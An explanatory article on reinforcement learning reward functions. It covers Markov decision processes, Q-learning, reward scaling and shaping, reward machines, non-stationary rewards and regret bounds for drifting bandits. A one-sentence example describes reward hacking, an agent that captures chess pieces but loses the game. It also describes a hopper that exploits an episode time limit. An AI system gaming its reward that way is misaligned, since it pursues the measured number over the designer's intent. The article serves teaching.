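# Changing reward functions and reward shaping in reinforcement learning

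## Rewards, policies and what a fixed reward function fixes

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. Engineers use it to train game players, robot controllers and language models. The program, called the agent, acts in an environment, receives a number called the reward after each action, and gradually comes to favour actions that lead to a higher total reward. The rule that produces the reward is the reward function. A punishment is just a negative reward, or a smaller one than the agent could have received.

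Textbook theory assumes that the reward function stays the same throughout training, but in practice designers often add temporary rewards to speed up learning, or revise the reward function as they watch the results. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that both the learner and the information available to guide it keep changing during training. Some changes to the reward function help an agent learn the intended task, and others teach it a different one. Knowing what a fixed reward function determines helps to tell them apart.

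### States, actions and rewards

The standard model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. A state describes the agent's situation in enough detail that knowing the earlier history would not improve predictions of what comes next. An action is something the agent can do in a state. The transition probabilities, P(s′ | s, a), give the chance that action a in state s leads to next state s′, and the reward function, R(s, a, s′), assigns a number to that transition. The model also includes a discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of later rewards relative to earlier ones.

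A fixed reward function can still involve chance. A slot machine pays out at random, but its reward function is fixed as long as the odds don't change.

Consider a corridor of six states, numbered 0 to 5. At each step the agent moves one state left or right, except that moving left from state 0 leaves it there. Reaching state 5 gives a reward of +10 and ends the episode (one complete run of the task). Every other step gives 0, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

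A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions in each state. "Always go right" is a policy, and so is "go right with probability 0.8". To compare policies one needs the return, the sum of rewards from a given moment on, with later rewards discounted:

Gₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γ rₜ₊₂ + γ² rₜ₊₃ + …

Here rₜ₊₁ is the reward for the action at time t, rₜ₊₂ is the reward for the next one, and so on. From state 3 the direct route takes two steps, to state 4 and then to state 5, so its return is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. A detour through state 2 takes four steps, so its return is 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29. Both routes collect the same +10, and the detour has a lower return only because it collects the reward two steps later.

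With γ equal to 1, both routes would return 10, so the agent would have no incentive to take the shorter one. Designers can encourage speed without discounting by penalizing each time step instead. *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications* (Ibrahim, Mostafa and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a grid in which reaching the goal earns +10 and every other move earns −1. Under that rule, with γ still at 1, the direct route from state 3 returns 9 and the detour returns 7.

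Standard methods use a single number as the reward, so a designer who cares about both speed and safety has to combine them in a weighted sum and choose the weights. Ibrahim and colleagues describe a dispute over whether one number is enough. Some researchers hold that maximising it could produce language, social intelligence and other abilities, while others argue that ethical or conflicting aims need several numbers kept separate.

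### Values and the best policy

A policy's value function, V(s), is the expected return from state s under that policy. Its action-value function, Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following the policy. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value in any state. Every Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions and γ below 1 has at least one optimal policy.

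In the corridor the optimal policy is to go right everywhere. These are its values, to two decimals:

| State | Value | Going right | Going left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.56 | 6.56 | 5.90 |
| 1 | 7.29 | 7.29 | 5.90 |
| 2 | 8.10 | 8.10 | 6.56 |
| 3 | 9.00 | 9.00 | 7.29 |
| 4 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 8.10 |

State 5 has value 0 because the +10 is received on the step that enters it and no reward follows. The entry for going left from state 3 is again the value of the detour, which takes one wasted step and then the best route from state 2, giving 0.9 × 8.10 = 7.29.

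Once the transitions, the reward function and γ are fixed, each policy has a definite value in each state, whether or not any agent has tried it. The set of optimal policies is therefore fixed before training starts and doesn't change as the agent learns. The reward function does not determine how long it takes to find an optimal policy, or which one the agent finds if there are several.

### How an agent learns the values

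Q-learning, which Chris Watkins introduced in 1989, finds the optimal action values without any prior knowledge of the transitions. The agent keeps a table with one estimate Q(s, a) for every state and action. After each step it revises one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

In this formula, s is the state the agent was in, a the action it took, r the reward it received and s′ the state it reached. The term maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) is the highest current estimate among the actions a′ available in s′, and it is 0 if s′ ends the episode. The sum r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) is the target, a new estimate of the action's value. The bracketed expression is the error, which is the target minus the old entry. The step size α (alpha), between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the error that the update adds to the old entry.

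Suppose every entry starts at 0, α is 0.5, and the agent walks straight from state 0 to state 5. The first four steps change nothing, since the reward and all the estimates are 0. The last step raises the entry for going right in state 4 to 0.5 × 10 = 5. On a second straight walk, the effect of the reward moves back one state, to state 3. The step from 3 to 4 has a target of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so the entry for going right in state 3 rises to 2.25. The last step then raises the entry for state 4 to 7.5.

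The update uses its own estimates as part of the target, which is called bootstrapping. Early targets are therefore wrong, and the method relies on later visits to correct them. In the finite case, the table converges to the optimal action values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the step sizes shrink slowly enough to overcome the bad early estimates but fast enough for the noise to die out. The proof also requires the rewards to come from a fixed rule.

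### Which changes to the numbers matter

The size of the numbers is partly arbitrary. Nothing about the corridor requires +10 at the goal, and +30 would do as well.

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number never changes which policies are best. With a factor of 3, the direct route from state 3 returns 27 and the detour 21.87, and every other comparison also keeps its order. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) notes that this holds whatever the transitions are. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists positive scaling among the transformations that preserve optimal policies, along with potential shaping, which adds differences between numbers assigned to the states. The factor has to be positive because multiplying by −1 would make the direct route return −9, and the best policy would be never to arrive.

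The scale of the rewards does matter for agents that deliberately keep some randomness in their behaviour. Many modern methods add a bonus for entropy, roughly the unpredictability of the policy, so that the agent favours better actions without committing to them entirely. According to *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), multiplying the rewards by a factor above 1 tends to make the best "soft" policy less random, and a factor below 1 tends to make it more random. For example, in the basic version of the method, an agent making a single choice between actions worth 1 and 0 picks the better one about 73% of the time. If both rewards are multiplied by 5, that rises to about 99%.

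Adding a constant to every reward is riskier, and its effect depends on whether the task ends. In a continuing task, the interaction is ongoing and does not break into episodes (Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu, 2025, *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*). An example is regulating the temperature of a plant that runs day and night. In such a task, an extra reward of c on every step adds c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1 − γ) to every return. Every policy gains the same amount, so their ranking does not change.

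In an episodic task, a policy that takes more steps collects the constant more often. The following table shows the return from state 3 after adding a constant to the reward at every step of the corridor, including the last.

| Behaviour from state 3 | Original reward | +1 per step | +2 per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct route | 9.00 | 10.90 | 12.80 |
| Detour through state 2 | 7.29 | 10.73 | 14.17 |
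| Pacing back and forth forever | 0.00 | 10.00 | 20.00 |

With +1, the direct route is still slightly better. With +2, the best policy is to pace the corridor and never reach the goal. The threshold follows from the choice in state 4, where stepping right earns the agent +10 but gives up every later reward of c. Those rewards have a discounted value at that moment of 0.9 × c/(1 − 0.9) = 9c, so finishing is better only while 9c is less than 10, or c is below about 1.11.

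Subtracting a constant from every reward favours shorter episodes instead. This does no harm in the corridor as it stands, because the goal is the only exit. But if a step left from state 0 also ended the episode, with no reward, and 5 were subtracted from the reward at every step, the walk from state 1 to the goal would return about −9.9 and the walk to the worthless exit −9.5. The agent would then do best to take the worthless exit, which is nearer. *Extending Differential Temporal Difference Methods for Episodic Problems* (De Asis, Elsayed and He, 2026) states the general result that a large enough constant makes it optimal to finish as fast as possible if it is subtracted, and to prolong the episode if it is added.

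This matters in practice because some algorithms subtract the average reward from each reward, since estimates centred near zero are easier to learn. De Asis and colleagues show how to do this safely in tasks that end, by treating the end of an episode as a state that loops back to itself forever with a reward of 0. Adding a constant to every real step but not to the loop changes the returns of short and long episodes by different amounts, so they add it to the loop too. When γ is below 1, the loop's constants can be included in the final step's reward, by adding c/(1 − γ) to that step instead of c. In the corridor with c = 2, this adds 20 to the last step. The direct route from state 3 then returns 29 and the detour 27.29, each 20 more than under the original reward.

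### Rewards that come rarely or late

Two reward functions can have the same optimal policy, yet one can make that policy much harder to find. The corridor's reward is sparse, meaning that almost every step earns 0. An agent that starts at state 0 and chooses left or right by coin flip needs 30 steps on average to reach the goal for the first time. If the goal is at state 50, the average is 2,550. Every Q-learning update is 0 until the agent first reaches the goal, so it learns nothing before then.

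A straight corridor is a mild case because a wrong step sets the agent back only one step. If every step left returned the agent to state 0, an agent that chose its direction by coin flip would take about 2.1 million steps on average to reach a goal at state 20. Such tasks are fairly common. For example, a robot that drops a part halfway through an assembly may have to start over.

After reaching the goal once, the agent still has to work out which of its actions deserve credit. A chess player rewarded only for winning gets one number after perhaps forty moves, some good and some bad. In the Q-learning example, the first success changed only the entry for state 4. If the agent keeps walking straight to the goal, the entry for state 0 stays at zero until the fifth episode. Delay also adds noise, because the outcome reflects everything that happened between the action and the outcome.

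Bahrpeyma counts sparse, delayed and weakly informative rewards among the central obstacles to efficient learning. They are the usual reason for adding a shaping reward, which is an extra reward for progress on top of the task reward. A designer might, for example, add the +2 per step to encourage an idle agent to move, but the optimal policy would then be to keep moving and never arrive.

### When the table is too large

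A table of values works for six states, but there are far too many possible camera images to list in one, so most current systems use function approximation. A neural network, or another formula with adjustable parameters, estimates the values, and an update for one state also changes the estimates for similar states. Policy-gradient learning adjusts the policy's parameters directly to increase expected return. It often uses a critic, a learned value function that helps estimate whether an action turned out better or worse than expected. Many systems also store past transitions, with the rewards received at the time, in a replay buffer and continue to learn from them long afterward.

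These methods all optimise the reward as written, which is only the designer's attempt to express an intention in numbers. An agent that earns points for capturing chess pieces may learn to capture pieces and lose the game, which is a simple case of reward hacking.

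## What it means for a reward to change during learning

A reward function changes during learning when a person or program revises the rule that produces the rewards, so that the same action with the same result later earns a different reward. For example, the designer of the six-state corridor might cut the goal reward from +10 to +4 after the hundredth episode. The reward function has not changed if the agent earns more in its hundredth episode than in its first only because it has learned to walk straight to the goal.

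Chen and Allen (2025), in *Non-stationary and Varying-discounting Markov Decision Processes for Reinforcement Learning*, define non-stationarity formally. A decision process is stationary if the probabilities of each next state and reward, given the current state and action, are the same at every time step. Otherwise it is non-stationary, and the reward function needs a time index, rₜ(s, a, s′). Values also need a time index, and the best action in a state can change between time steps, so a policy becomes a sequence of policies, one for each step.

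Transitions can change while the reward function stays the same. In *Space-Sampled Value Decay*, Störck, Hartmann and colleagues (2026) trained agents to drive a car up a hill while its engine gradually lost power. The agent has to find a new way up, but the reward function does not change.

Rewards can also vary under a fixed rule when its input varies. Bahrpeyma distinguishes this from a change in the rule by writing the rule with parameters θ and an input x. The rule changes only when θ changes, however much the rewards vary with x.

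### Fixed rules with a changing input

A courier robot might earn +10 for a delivery before noon and +2 for a later one. The reward for the same delivery drops at noon, but the rule included the time of day from the start. If the robot can see a clock, it has an ordinary fixed reward function, but otherwise its rewards seem to change for no reason.

*Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives* (Creus Castanyer, Romoff and Berseth, 2023) uses the example of a reward that differs between odd and even time steps. Suppose one button gives a reward of 1 on odd steps and 0 on even steps, and a second button does the reverse. An agent that knows whether the step is odd or even can get 1 every time, but an agent that doesn't know, and can't remember which button it pressed last, averages 0.5 however it mixes the two.

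Food that rewards only a hungry agent works in the same way. Suppose eating a pellet gives a reward of 1 if the agent has gone at least two steps without food, and 0 otherwise. An agent that eats at every step gets nothing after the first pellet, while one that eats at every third step gets 1 each time. If the state leaves out hunger, the estimated reward for eating averages over hungry and sated meals. This average shifts whenever the agent's eating habits shift, so the reward seems to change even though the rule is fixed. Adding the number of steps since the last meal to the state removes the problem. By contrast, a keeper who decides in the third week that the agent must wait four steps changes the reward rule itself.

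Some rewards depend on what the agent has already done. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, describe a robot that has to fetch coffee and take it to an office without stepping on any decorations. The robot gets a reward of 1 for reaching the office with the coffee and nothing for reaching it without, so its position alone does not determine the reward.

A reward machine has a small set of stages, rules for moving between them, and a reward for each move. In the coffee task, the machine starts in a "no coffee" stage and moves to a "has coffee" stage when the robot picks up the coffee. Reaching the office in the second stage ends the task with a reward of 1. Stepping on a decoration in either stage ends it with no reward.

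The designer of a reward machine writes all its stages and rules in advance. Toro Icarte and colleagues describe the agent as having different reward functions at different times, but an agent that observes both its position and the current stage faces an ordinary decision process with a fixed reward function. A reward machine that rewards reaching the next subgoal is therefore a fixed rule that takes the stage as input. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) applies the same idea to agents that see only part of their surroundings, for which the stage of a suitable machine can supply the missing history.

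Reward machines have a finite number of stages, so they can record that the robot has picked up the coffee, but they can't keep an open-ended count of its visits to a room. The standard version also assigns each move a single definite reward, which rules out noisy rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) removes this restriction.

### Adding the missing information to the state

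State augmentation, which adds to the state whatever the reward depends on, is a remedy for all of these examples. Adding a single number can make a large difference, as in the Last Moment problem from *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017). An agent can stay where it is for no reward, or jump once for +1 into a trap that gives a reward of -1 on every later step. The episode ends after a fixed number of steps.

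In a five-step episode with no discounting, jumping on the last step returns 1, on the fourth 0, and on the first −3. An agent that can see the remaining time learns to wait until the last step to jump, while one that can't does best to stay put and earn 0. The reward for jumping is the same at every step, but the return differs because a later jump leaves fewer steps for penalties before the episode ends.

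Without the clock, the agent also learns from conflicting targets. On the last step of an episode, the Q-learning target is only the reward, while on earlier steps it includes the estimated value of the next state. If the same state occurs at both times, its estimate settles between the two targets. Pardo and colleagues showed the effect on a grid with two goals, a penalty of 1 per move and episodes of three steps. The agent without the clock always headed for the nearest goal, even when it was too far away to reach in time, whereas the agent with the clock stayed still in those cases.

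Adding the remaining time to the agent's observations is right only if the time limit is part of the task. A simulated one-legged hopper that could see the remaining time learned to throw itself forward just before the end, gaining distance and then falling. That is the best policy if the task ends there, but not if the limit exists only to restart the simulator. In the second case, Pardo and colleagues recommend estimating the rewards that would have followed the cut-off, so that the agent learns as though the episode had continued.

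A novelty bonus is harder to classify. One common version is β/√N, where N is the number of visits to the state, including the current one, and β sets the size of the bonus. If β is 1, the bonus is 1 on the first visit, 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth. Only N changes, so this could be a fixed rule with a changing input. Yet Bahrpeyma lists such bonuses among the changing rewards, in effect treating the counts as parameters of the rule.

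Creus Castanyer and colleagues treat the bonus as changing if the agent can't see the visit counts, and as fixed if it can. This convention is more useful for understanding how the agent learns, because learning depends on whether the state the agent receives determines the reward. They tested this by giving the counts to the agent's neural network as an extra input. In a maze where reaching the goal took 75 coordinated moves, three algorithms came close to the best possible return only when they received the counts, even though one of them had a memory and could in principle have learned to count visits itself.

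The comparison with a method that trains separate policies for exploring and for doing the task was less one-sided. On the hardest version of the DeepSea benchmark, the best agent with counts scored 0.42 and the best agent trained by the other method scored 0.10. On an easier version, the best agent with counts scored 0.78 and the other method's best agent scored 0.95.

Adding visit counts to the state makes the set of states much larger. If the agent may have visited each of the six corridor states anywhere from 0 to 100 times, there are about a trillion combinations of counts. If the counts are never reset during training, they only go up, so the agent never meets the same combination twice. A table with a separate entry for each combination would be useless. A neural network can still learn if it generalises from similar counts, and the experiments suggest that it often can. Resetting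 the counts each episode also helps, because combinations then recur.

A fixed bonus can still conflict with the task. An agent that sees the counts can pursue novelty more skilfully, even when that leads it away from the goal.

### When adding information does not help

In principle, any changing reward can be written as a fixed function that takes the time as an input, by replacing the state s with the pair (t, s). This works well when the same sequence of changes recurs in every episode. In a gridworld that changed with the time step, Chen and Allen found that ordinary Q-learning failed to learn the best policy, while versions with separate values for each time step succeeded.

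Giving the agent a clock doesn't help when each moment comes only once. Störck and colleagues consider an agent that runs a single industrial machine, which wears out and never returns to its earlier condition. Knowing that it is at step 500,001 doesn't help the agent, because it has never experienced that step. In one of their tests, a lander can choose between two landing pads, and the reward switches from one pad to the other at random times. Because the switches are random, a clock would not help the agent choose a pad, but a light above the rewarded pad would.

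Bahrpeyma classifies shaping rewards computed from a potential, a number assigned to each state, by what they depend on. The same reasoning applies to other rewards. If the reward depends only on a schedule, adding the step number to the state is enough to make the reward fixed. If it depends on a summary that the agent can update from one step to the next, such as visit counts or a set of probabilities, adding that summary is enough. If it depends on the whole history and no shorter summary will do, no finite addition can make the reward fixed.

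A reward can also depend on the learner's own parameters. Suppose the reward for entering a state depends on the agent's current estimate of that state's value, which comes from a network with a million weights. To make the reward a fixed function of the state, the state would have to include all million weights, which change with every update and will almost certainly never return to the same values.

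The enlarged problem also differs from the original task, because the agent's actions affect what it learns, which changes the weights and therefore its later rewards. The best policy for the enlarged problem might then choose actions for their effect on the agent's own training. Proving that this policy is optimal would not show that the agent has learned the best policy for the original task, and Bahrpeyma warns against confusing the two.

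The method fails when changes to the reward depend on future events that the agent cannot know. For example, a judge might change her standards next month after seeing answers that the agent has not yet written. The present state does not determine what the new standards will be. At best, the agent can assign probabilities to possible revisions, if it knows what those are. The same problem arises if a designer recalculates an old reward using data collected since, because the agent could not have used those data when it acted.

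### What causes the change, and when

The cause of a change largely determines whether an agent could see it coming.

| Cause | Example | What would help to predict it |
|---|---|---|
| The world | Customers stop buying a product that the agent earns rewards for recommending | Market conditions, often hidden from the agent |
| A designer's schedule | A hint reward fades to zero over 1,000 episodes | The episode number |
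| The learner's experience | A novelty bonus shrinks with each visit | The visit counts |
| Measured performance | A program raises the collision penalty after a bad week | The recent collision record and the program's rule |
| A human or learned judge | A person becomes stricter as the agent's answers improve | The judge's standards |
| An opponent | A rival learns to counter the agent's favourite move | The rival's policy |

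A fixed rule can produce rewards that change permanently when an agent faces an opponent that learns. In rock-paper-scissors, the payoff for each pair of moves never changes. If a win earns 1 and a loss costs 1, playing rock earns 0 on average against an opponent who chooses at random. If the opponent learns to play paper 60% of the time and splits the rest evenly, rock earns −0.4 on average. The average depends on both the agent's move and the opponent's policy, which keeps changing as the opponent learns. Creus Castanyer and colleagues note that both rewards and transitions become non-stationary in this way when several agents learn together.

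Bahrpeyma has categories for reward changes driven by a schedule, experience, performance, or interaction with a person or another outside agent, and for changes that follow an external structure, such as the next stage of a lesson plan. The scheme excludes changes in the world itself because it uses the task reward as the fixed standard for judging everything else.

Bahrpeyma calls a shaping reward dynamic if new information changes it after learning has begun, and static if the designer fixed it in advance. Schedules are hard to classify under these definitions. The review counts a schedule written before training starts as dynamic, because training progress is a kind of new information, but it could equally be called static, since it is a fixed rule that takes the step number as an input.

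The timing of a change matters as well as its cause. If a designer revises the rule only between episodes, each episode has a single reward function and its return has a clear meaning. Revising the rule partway through an episode produces a return that mixes two reward functions. Suppose the corridor agent earns an extra +1 for each step to the right, and the designer removes this bonus just after the agent has stepped from state 3 to state 4. The agent's return from state 3 is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, whereas it would have been 10.9 under the old rule and 9 under the new one.

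Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, survey models that adapt to new experience without changing their weights. They distinguish abrupt changes from gradual ones, and one-way changes from those that recur. After an abrupt change, much of the agent's earlier experience may be misleading, whereas during gradual change, recent experience is still roughly right. If old conditions return, as seasonal prices do, experience that had become misleading is useful again, and an agent that has discarded it must start over. They also consider how visible the change is. An agent that is told about a new rule only has to adjust its behaviour, but after a hidden change it must first work out from its rewards that something is different.

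### How the change relates to the task reward

A changing reward can add to the task reward, replace it, or redistribute it. Bahrpeyma uses the term "dynamic reward shaping" only for additions. In this kind of shaping, the agent trains on the task reward plus an extra reward that is revised during training, but it is evaluated on the task reward alone.

When the reward is replaced, the agent trains on a substitute. For example, a language model may learn from a reward model, which predicts how people would rate the language model's answers, while developers retrain the reward model on new ratings. There may be no separate task reward to compare the substitute with, so a proof about additions to a task reward can't establish whether the substitute is good.

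Redistribution moves reward between the steps of an episode without changing the total. A five-step walk that ends with +10 could instead earn 2 per step. The agent then gets feedback sooner, although with discounting the return changes. Bahrpeyma groups this with relabelling, in which a program changes the goal after an attempt. If a robot was supposed to put a cup on the shelf but put it on the table, the program can record this as a successful attempt to put it on the table. Relabelling generally changes the total reward.

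A fourth group of methods keeps the reward unchanged and instead changes, for example, how the agent chooses actions or which tasks it practises. In Bahrpeyma's sample, human feedback is always used to replace the reward or to influence the policy directly, never as a revised addition to the task reward.

The review also grades methods by the strength of the theory behind them. The top grade goes to methods with a proof that the extra reward leaves the best policies unchanged, and the bottom grade to those with only experimental support. The review counts 21 shaping methods whose extra reward changes during learning, and none of those that adjust it based on measured performance earns the top grade. Bahrpeyma collected this sample by following citations rather than by a systematic search, and presents the result as a pattern in the sample without claiming that such a method is impossible.

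Bahrpeyma proposed all these categories in a 2026 preprint and says they are not established terms. Other researchers use "shaping" and "dynamic" more loosely. The categories are still useful for checking which results apply to a given method, since a proof about a reward added to the original does not automatically cover one that replaces it.

### Skinner's shaping and the machine-learning kind

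The word "shaping" originally described a changing reward. The psychologist B. F. Skinner used it for training animals by successive approximation. To teach a pigeon to peck a disc, a trainer might first give it food for turning towards the disc, then only for stepping towards it, then only for bringing its beak close, and finally only for pecking. The trainer raises the criterion each time the bird reliably meets it, so the bird stops getting food for behavior that was rewarded earlier in training.

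In Skinner's sense of shaping, the trainer revises the reward rule in response to performance, and each new criterion replaces the last. In machine learning, shaping usually means adding an extra reward to the task reward, and the extra reward may stay the same throughout. For example, adding a small, fixed reward for progress towards a goal is shaping in this sense but not in Skinner's. The pigeon's training doesn't fit the usual machine learning sense because the food isn't added to a separate task reward.

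Bahrpeyma traces the modern method back to Skinner's 1938 work through Marco Dorigo and Marco Colombetti, who published a book on training physical robots in 1998. They called their approach robot shaping, borrowing "shaping" from animal training. In their experiments, a computer program acted as the trainer and, as Skinner did with his pigeon, rewarded a robot for partial success, such as moving closer to a light. But the criterion no longer had to change, because a rule that rewards any movement towards the light can stay the same throughout training. Changing criteria survive more clearly in curriculum learning, where a designer starts the agent on easy tasks and makes them harder as it improves.

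## What counts as success when the task reward drifts

When the task changes, no single policy is best throughout. The best policy for recommending products in March may be a poor one by June if customers' tastes shift. Success therefore can't be measured by closeness to a single optimal policy.

The simplest setting for this problem is the multi-armed bandit. At each trial the agent chooses one of K actions and receives a reward. There are no states, so a choice has no effect on later rewards. *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards* (Besbes, Gur and Zeevi, 2014) studies bandits in which the expected reward of each action can drift. In the formulas below, μₜ(a) is the expected reward of action a at trial t, aₜ is the action the agent takes, and T is the number of trials.

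### Static and dynamic regret

Regret is the reward an agent loses compared with a benchmark. Static regret compares the agent with the best single action in hindsight:

Static regret = maxₐ Σₜ μₜ(a) − Σₜ μₜ(aₜ)

Dynamic regret compares it with an agent that takes the best action at every trial:

Dynamic regret = Σₜ maxₐ μₜ(a) − Σₜ μₜ(aₜ)

The two can differ greatly. Suppose action A gives a reward of 1 on each of the first 500 trials and 0 on each of the next 500, while action B gives the reverse.

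| Behaviour | Expected total reward | Static regret | Dynamic regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always choose A | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| Choose by coin flip | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| Switch from A to B 20 trials after the change | 980 | −480 | 20 |

An agent that ignores the change has no static regret, because every fixed choice earns 500, but it still misses half of the available reward. Besbes and colleagues point out that the gap between the two benchmarks can grow in proportion to T.

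Dynamic regret treats every version of the reward as correct. That makes sense when customers' tastes change, but not when a designer lowers a collision penalty by mistake. An agent with zero dynamic regret would then start colliding as soon as doing so increased its return. Dynamic regret on the training reward also doesn't make sense when only a shaping reward changes, because the agent should still be judged by the task reward.

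Calculating dynamic regret requires knowing the best policy at every moment, which is rarely possible outside a simulation. Run and Ding recommend that evaluators also report how well an agent recovers after each change, since average return can hide this. For example, if the reward changes every 1,000 trials, an agent that always earns 0.9 per trial has the same average as one that earns nothing for the first 100 trials after each change and 1 per trial for the rest.

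### The variation budget

How closely an agent can track the best action depends on how much the rewards move. Besbes and colleagues limit this movement with a variation budget V:

Σₜ maxₐ |μₜ₊₁(a) − μₜ(a)| ≤ V

In the example above, the rewards of both actions change by 1 on the same trial. The formula counts only the largest change on each trial, so the total variation is 1. A hundred shifts of 0.01 would give the same total, and the definition doesn't limit the number of changes.

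The variation budget also includes reward changes that don't affect which action is best. If the reward for every action drops by 0.5, the variation is 0.5 but the best action stays the same.

In *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Nonaka, Ambrozak and colleagues (2025) use versions of these measures for tasks with states. Dynamic regret is the difference between the best possible value of the starting state and its value under the agent's policy, summed over all episodes. The variation budget for rewards is the sum of the largest changes in reward at each step between consecutive episodes. A separate budget covers changes in transition probabilities.

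Suppose episodes in the six-state corridor last at most ten steps and reaching the goal pays 1. Cutting that reward to 0.4 adds 0.6 to the total variation in reward for each of the ten steps, or 6 in all. But going right is still best, so an agent that has already learned to go right incurs no regret.

### Remembering and forgetting

An agent that averages all of an action's past rewards adapts more slowly as its experience grows. Suppose an action yields a reward of 1 for 1,000 trials and then 0. After 20 more trials, the average is 1,000/1,020, or about 0.98, although the action now yields 0.

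With a constant step size, the estimate adapts much faster. After each trial, the agent moves its estimate a fixed fraction α of the way towards the latest reward. If α is 0.1 and the estimate had settled at 1, each reward of 0 cuts the estimate by 10%. After 20 such trials, it is 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12. If another action gives a steady reward of 0.5, this agent switches to it after 7 bad trials, while the agent with the plain average needs 1,001.

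The plain average follows the same formula with α equal to 1/n on the nth trial. Q-learning's convergence proof also requires shrinking step sizes. Smaller steps let an agent settle on the right values under a fixed reward function, but they slow its learning when the rewards change.

Fast forgetting makes the estimate noisier when the reward isn't changing. Suppose an action gives a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability. With α at 0.1, the estimate is typically off from the true value of 0.5 by about 0.11, however long the agent continues. That is as noisy as an average of 19 trials. A plain average of 1,000 trials is typically off by only 0.016.

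A sliding window, which averages only the last W rewards, has the same trade-off. In the forgetting example, a window of 20 trials gives an estimate of 0 after 20 bad trials, while a window of 100 gives 0.8. Discounting keeps all the old rewards but multiplies their weights by a constant factor at every trial. A constant step size of 0.1 is equivalent to discounting by 0.9. The right window or factor depends on how fast the rewards change, which the agent usually doesn't know.

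Sliding windows also work for tasks with states, where an agent can estimate both rewards and transitions from recent data. Nonaka and colleagues describe one such method, by Cheung and colleagues, that adds extra optimism to these estimates to encourage exploration.

An agent that forgets old evidence also needs to explore, because it can't detect a change in the reward for an action it no longer tries. If action B improves while the agent keeps choosing A, the agent gets no new evidence about B. Discarding the old evidence helps only if the resulting uncertainty leads the agent to try B again.

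### Rewards chosen by an adversary

Some researchers make no assumption about how much the rewards change. Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour (2009), in *Online Markov Decision Processes*, let an adversary choose a new reward function at every step. The transitions stay fixed and the agent knows them. After each step the agent sees the full reward function, including rewards for actions it did not take. One of their examples is a shop manager who can predict demand but not changes in prices and storage costs.

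No agent can guarantee low dynamic regret against an unrestricted adversary. If a coin flip determines which of two actions will give a reward of 1 at each of T trials, the best sequence of actions collects a total reward of T, but no agent can expect more than T/2. Even-Dar and colleagues therefore use static regret, which compares the agent with the best fixed policy in hindsight.

Even this is difficult with many states. Standard methods for combining expert advice give more weight to experts that have done well, and each policy could count as an expert. The corridor has only 32 policies that pick one action per state, but a similar corridor with 100 choices has about 10³⁰. Past actions also affect current rewards, because an agent that switches policies starts from wherever the old policy took it.

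Even-Dar and colleagues assume that the old policy's influence fades within a limited period, the mixing time. Their regret bounds depend on the mixing time and on the logarithm of the number of actions, but not on the number of states. In an earlier version of this work, *Experts in a Markov Decision Process* (2004), they found that the problem becomes computationally hard if the transitions change too.

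*Large Scale Markov Decision Processes with Changing Rewards* (2019) lets the adversary respond to the agent's past states and actions, but still compares the agent with the best fixed policy. An agent can meet this kind of guarantee and still track the changing reward poorly, as the agent that always chose A did.

### Why scheduled restarts lead to T^(2/3)

Over a short enough period, the rewards change little, so low static regret also means low dynamic regret. Besbes and colleagues use this in their Rexp3 algorithm, which divides the trials into batches and restarts learning in each one.

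At the start of each batch, the agent resets every action's weight to 1. It usually picks actions in proportion to their weights, but for a small share of its choices it picks among all actions with equal probability. After each choice, it divides the reward by the probability of picking that action and uses the result to raise the action's weight. The division compensates for trying some actions less often.

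With suitable settings, the dynamic regret of Rexp3 is at most a constant times (K log K · V)^(1/3) T^(2/3). Besbes and colleagues prove that no algorithm's worst-case regret can improve on (KV)^(1/3) T^(2/3) by more than a constant factor. The results assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that the variation stays within V, and that the changes do not depend on the agent's choices. The agent needs to know V and T to choose the batch length.

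The exponent comes from balancing two sources of regret. Ignoring K and constant factors, learning afresh in each batch of Δ trials adds about √Δ regret, or T/√Δ over all T/Δ batches. Drift within the batches adds at most about VΔ, because on each trial a fixed action can fall behind the best one by an amount proportional to the variation in its batch. Longer batches reduce the first term and increase the second. The two are equal when Δ is (T/V)^(2/3), which makes each V^(1/3) T^(2/3).

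For a million trials and a variation budget of 8, this gives 400 batches of 2,500 trials and a regret on the order of 20,000. If the rewards never changed, the regret would be on the order of √T, or 1,000.

A simple example shows why a better algorithm can't avoid this loss. Suppose that in each of the 400 batches, one of two actions, chosen at random, gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.52, and the other does so with probability 0.50. A change of 0.02 per batch adds up to the budget of 8. But it takes on the order of 1/0.02², or 2,500, trials to tell the actions apart, and by then the batch is over. Losing something like 0.02 on each of a million trials again gives a regret on the order of 20,000.

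If the budget grows in proportion to T, so does the regret, and the agent's average reward does not converge to the best possible average.

Besbes and colleagues tested Rexp3 on two actions whose expected rewards rose and fell in opposite waves. They ran 20,000 repetitions for each of several horizons between 3,000 and 40,000 trials. With V fixed at 3, regret grew roughly as T^0.70, close to the predicted T^0.67. When V grew with the square root of T, the measured exponent was 0.92, compared with a predicted 0.83. The measured exponent was higher than predicted in all ten of their settings for the growth of V, which may have been because the horizons were too short for the exponents to settle. Besbes and colleagues see the results as support for the theory.

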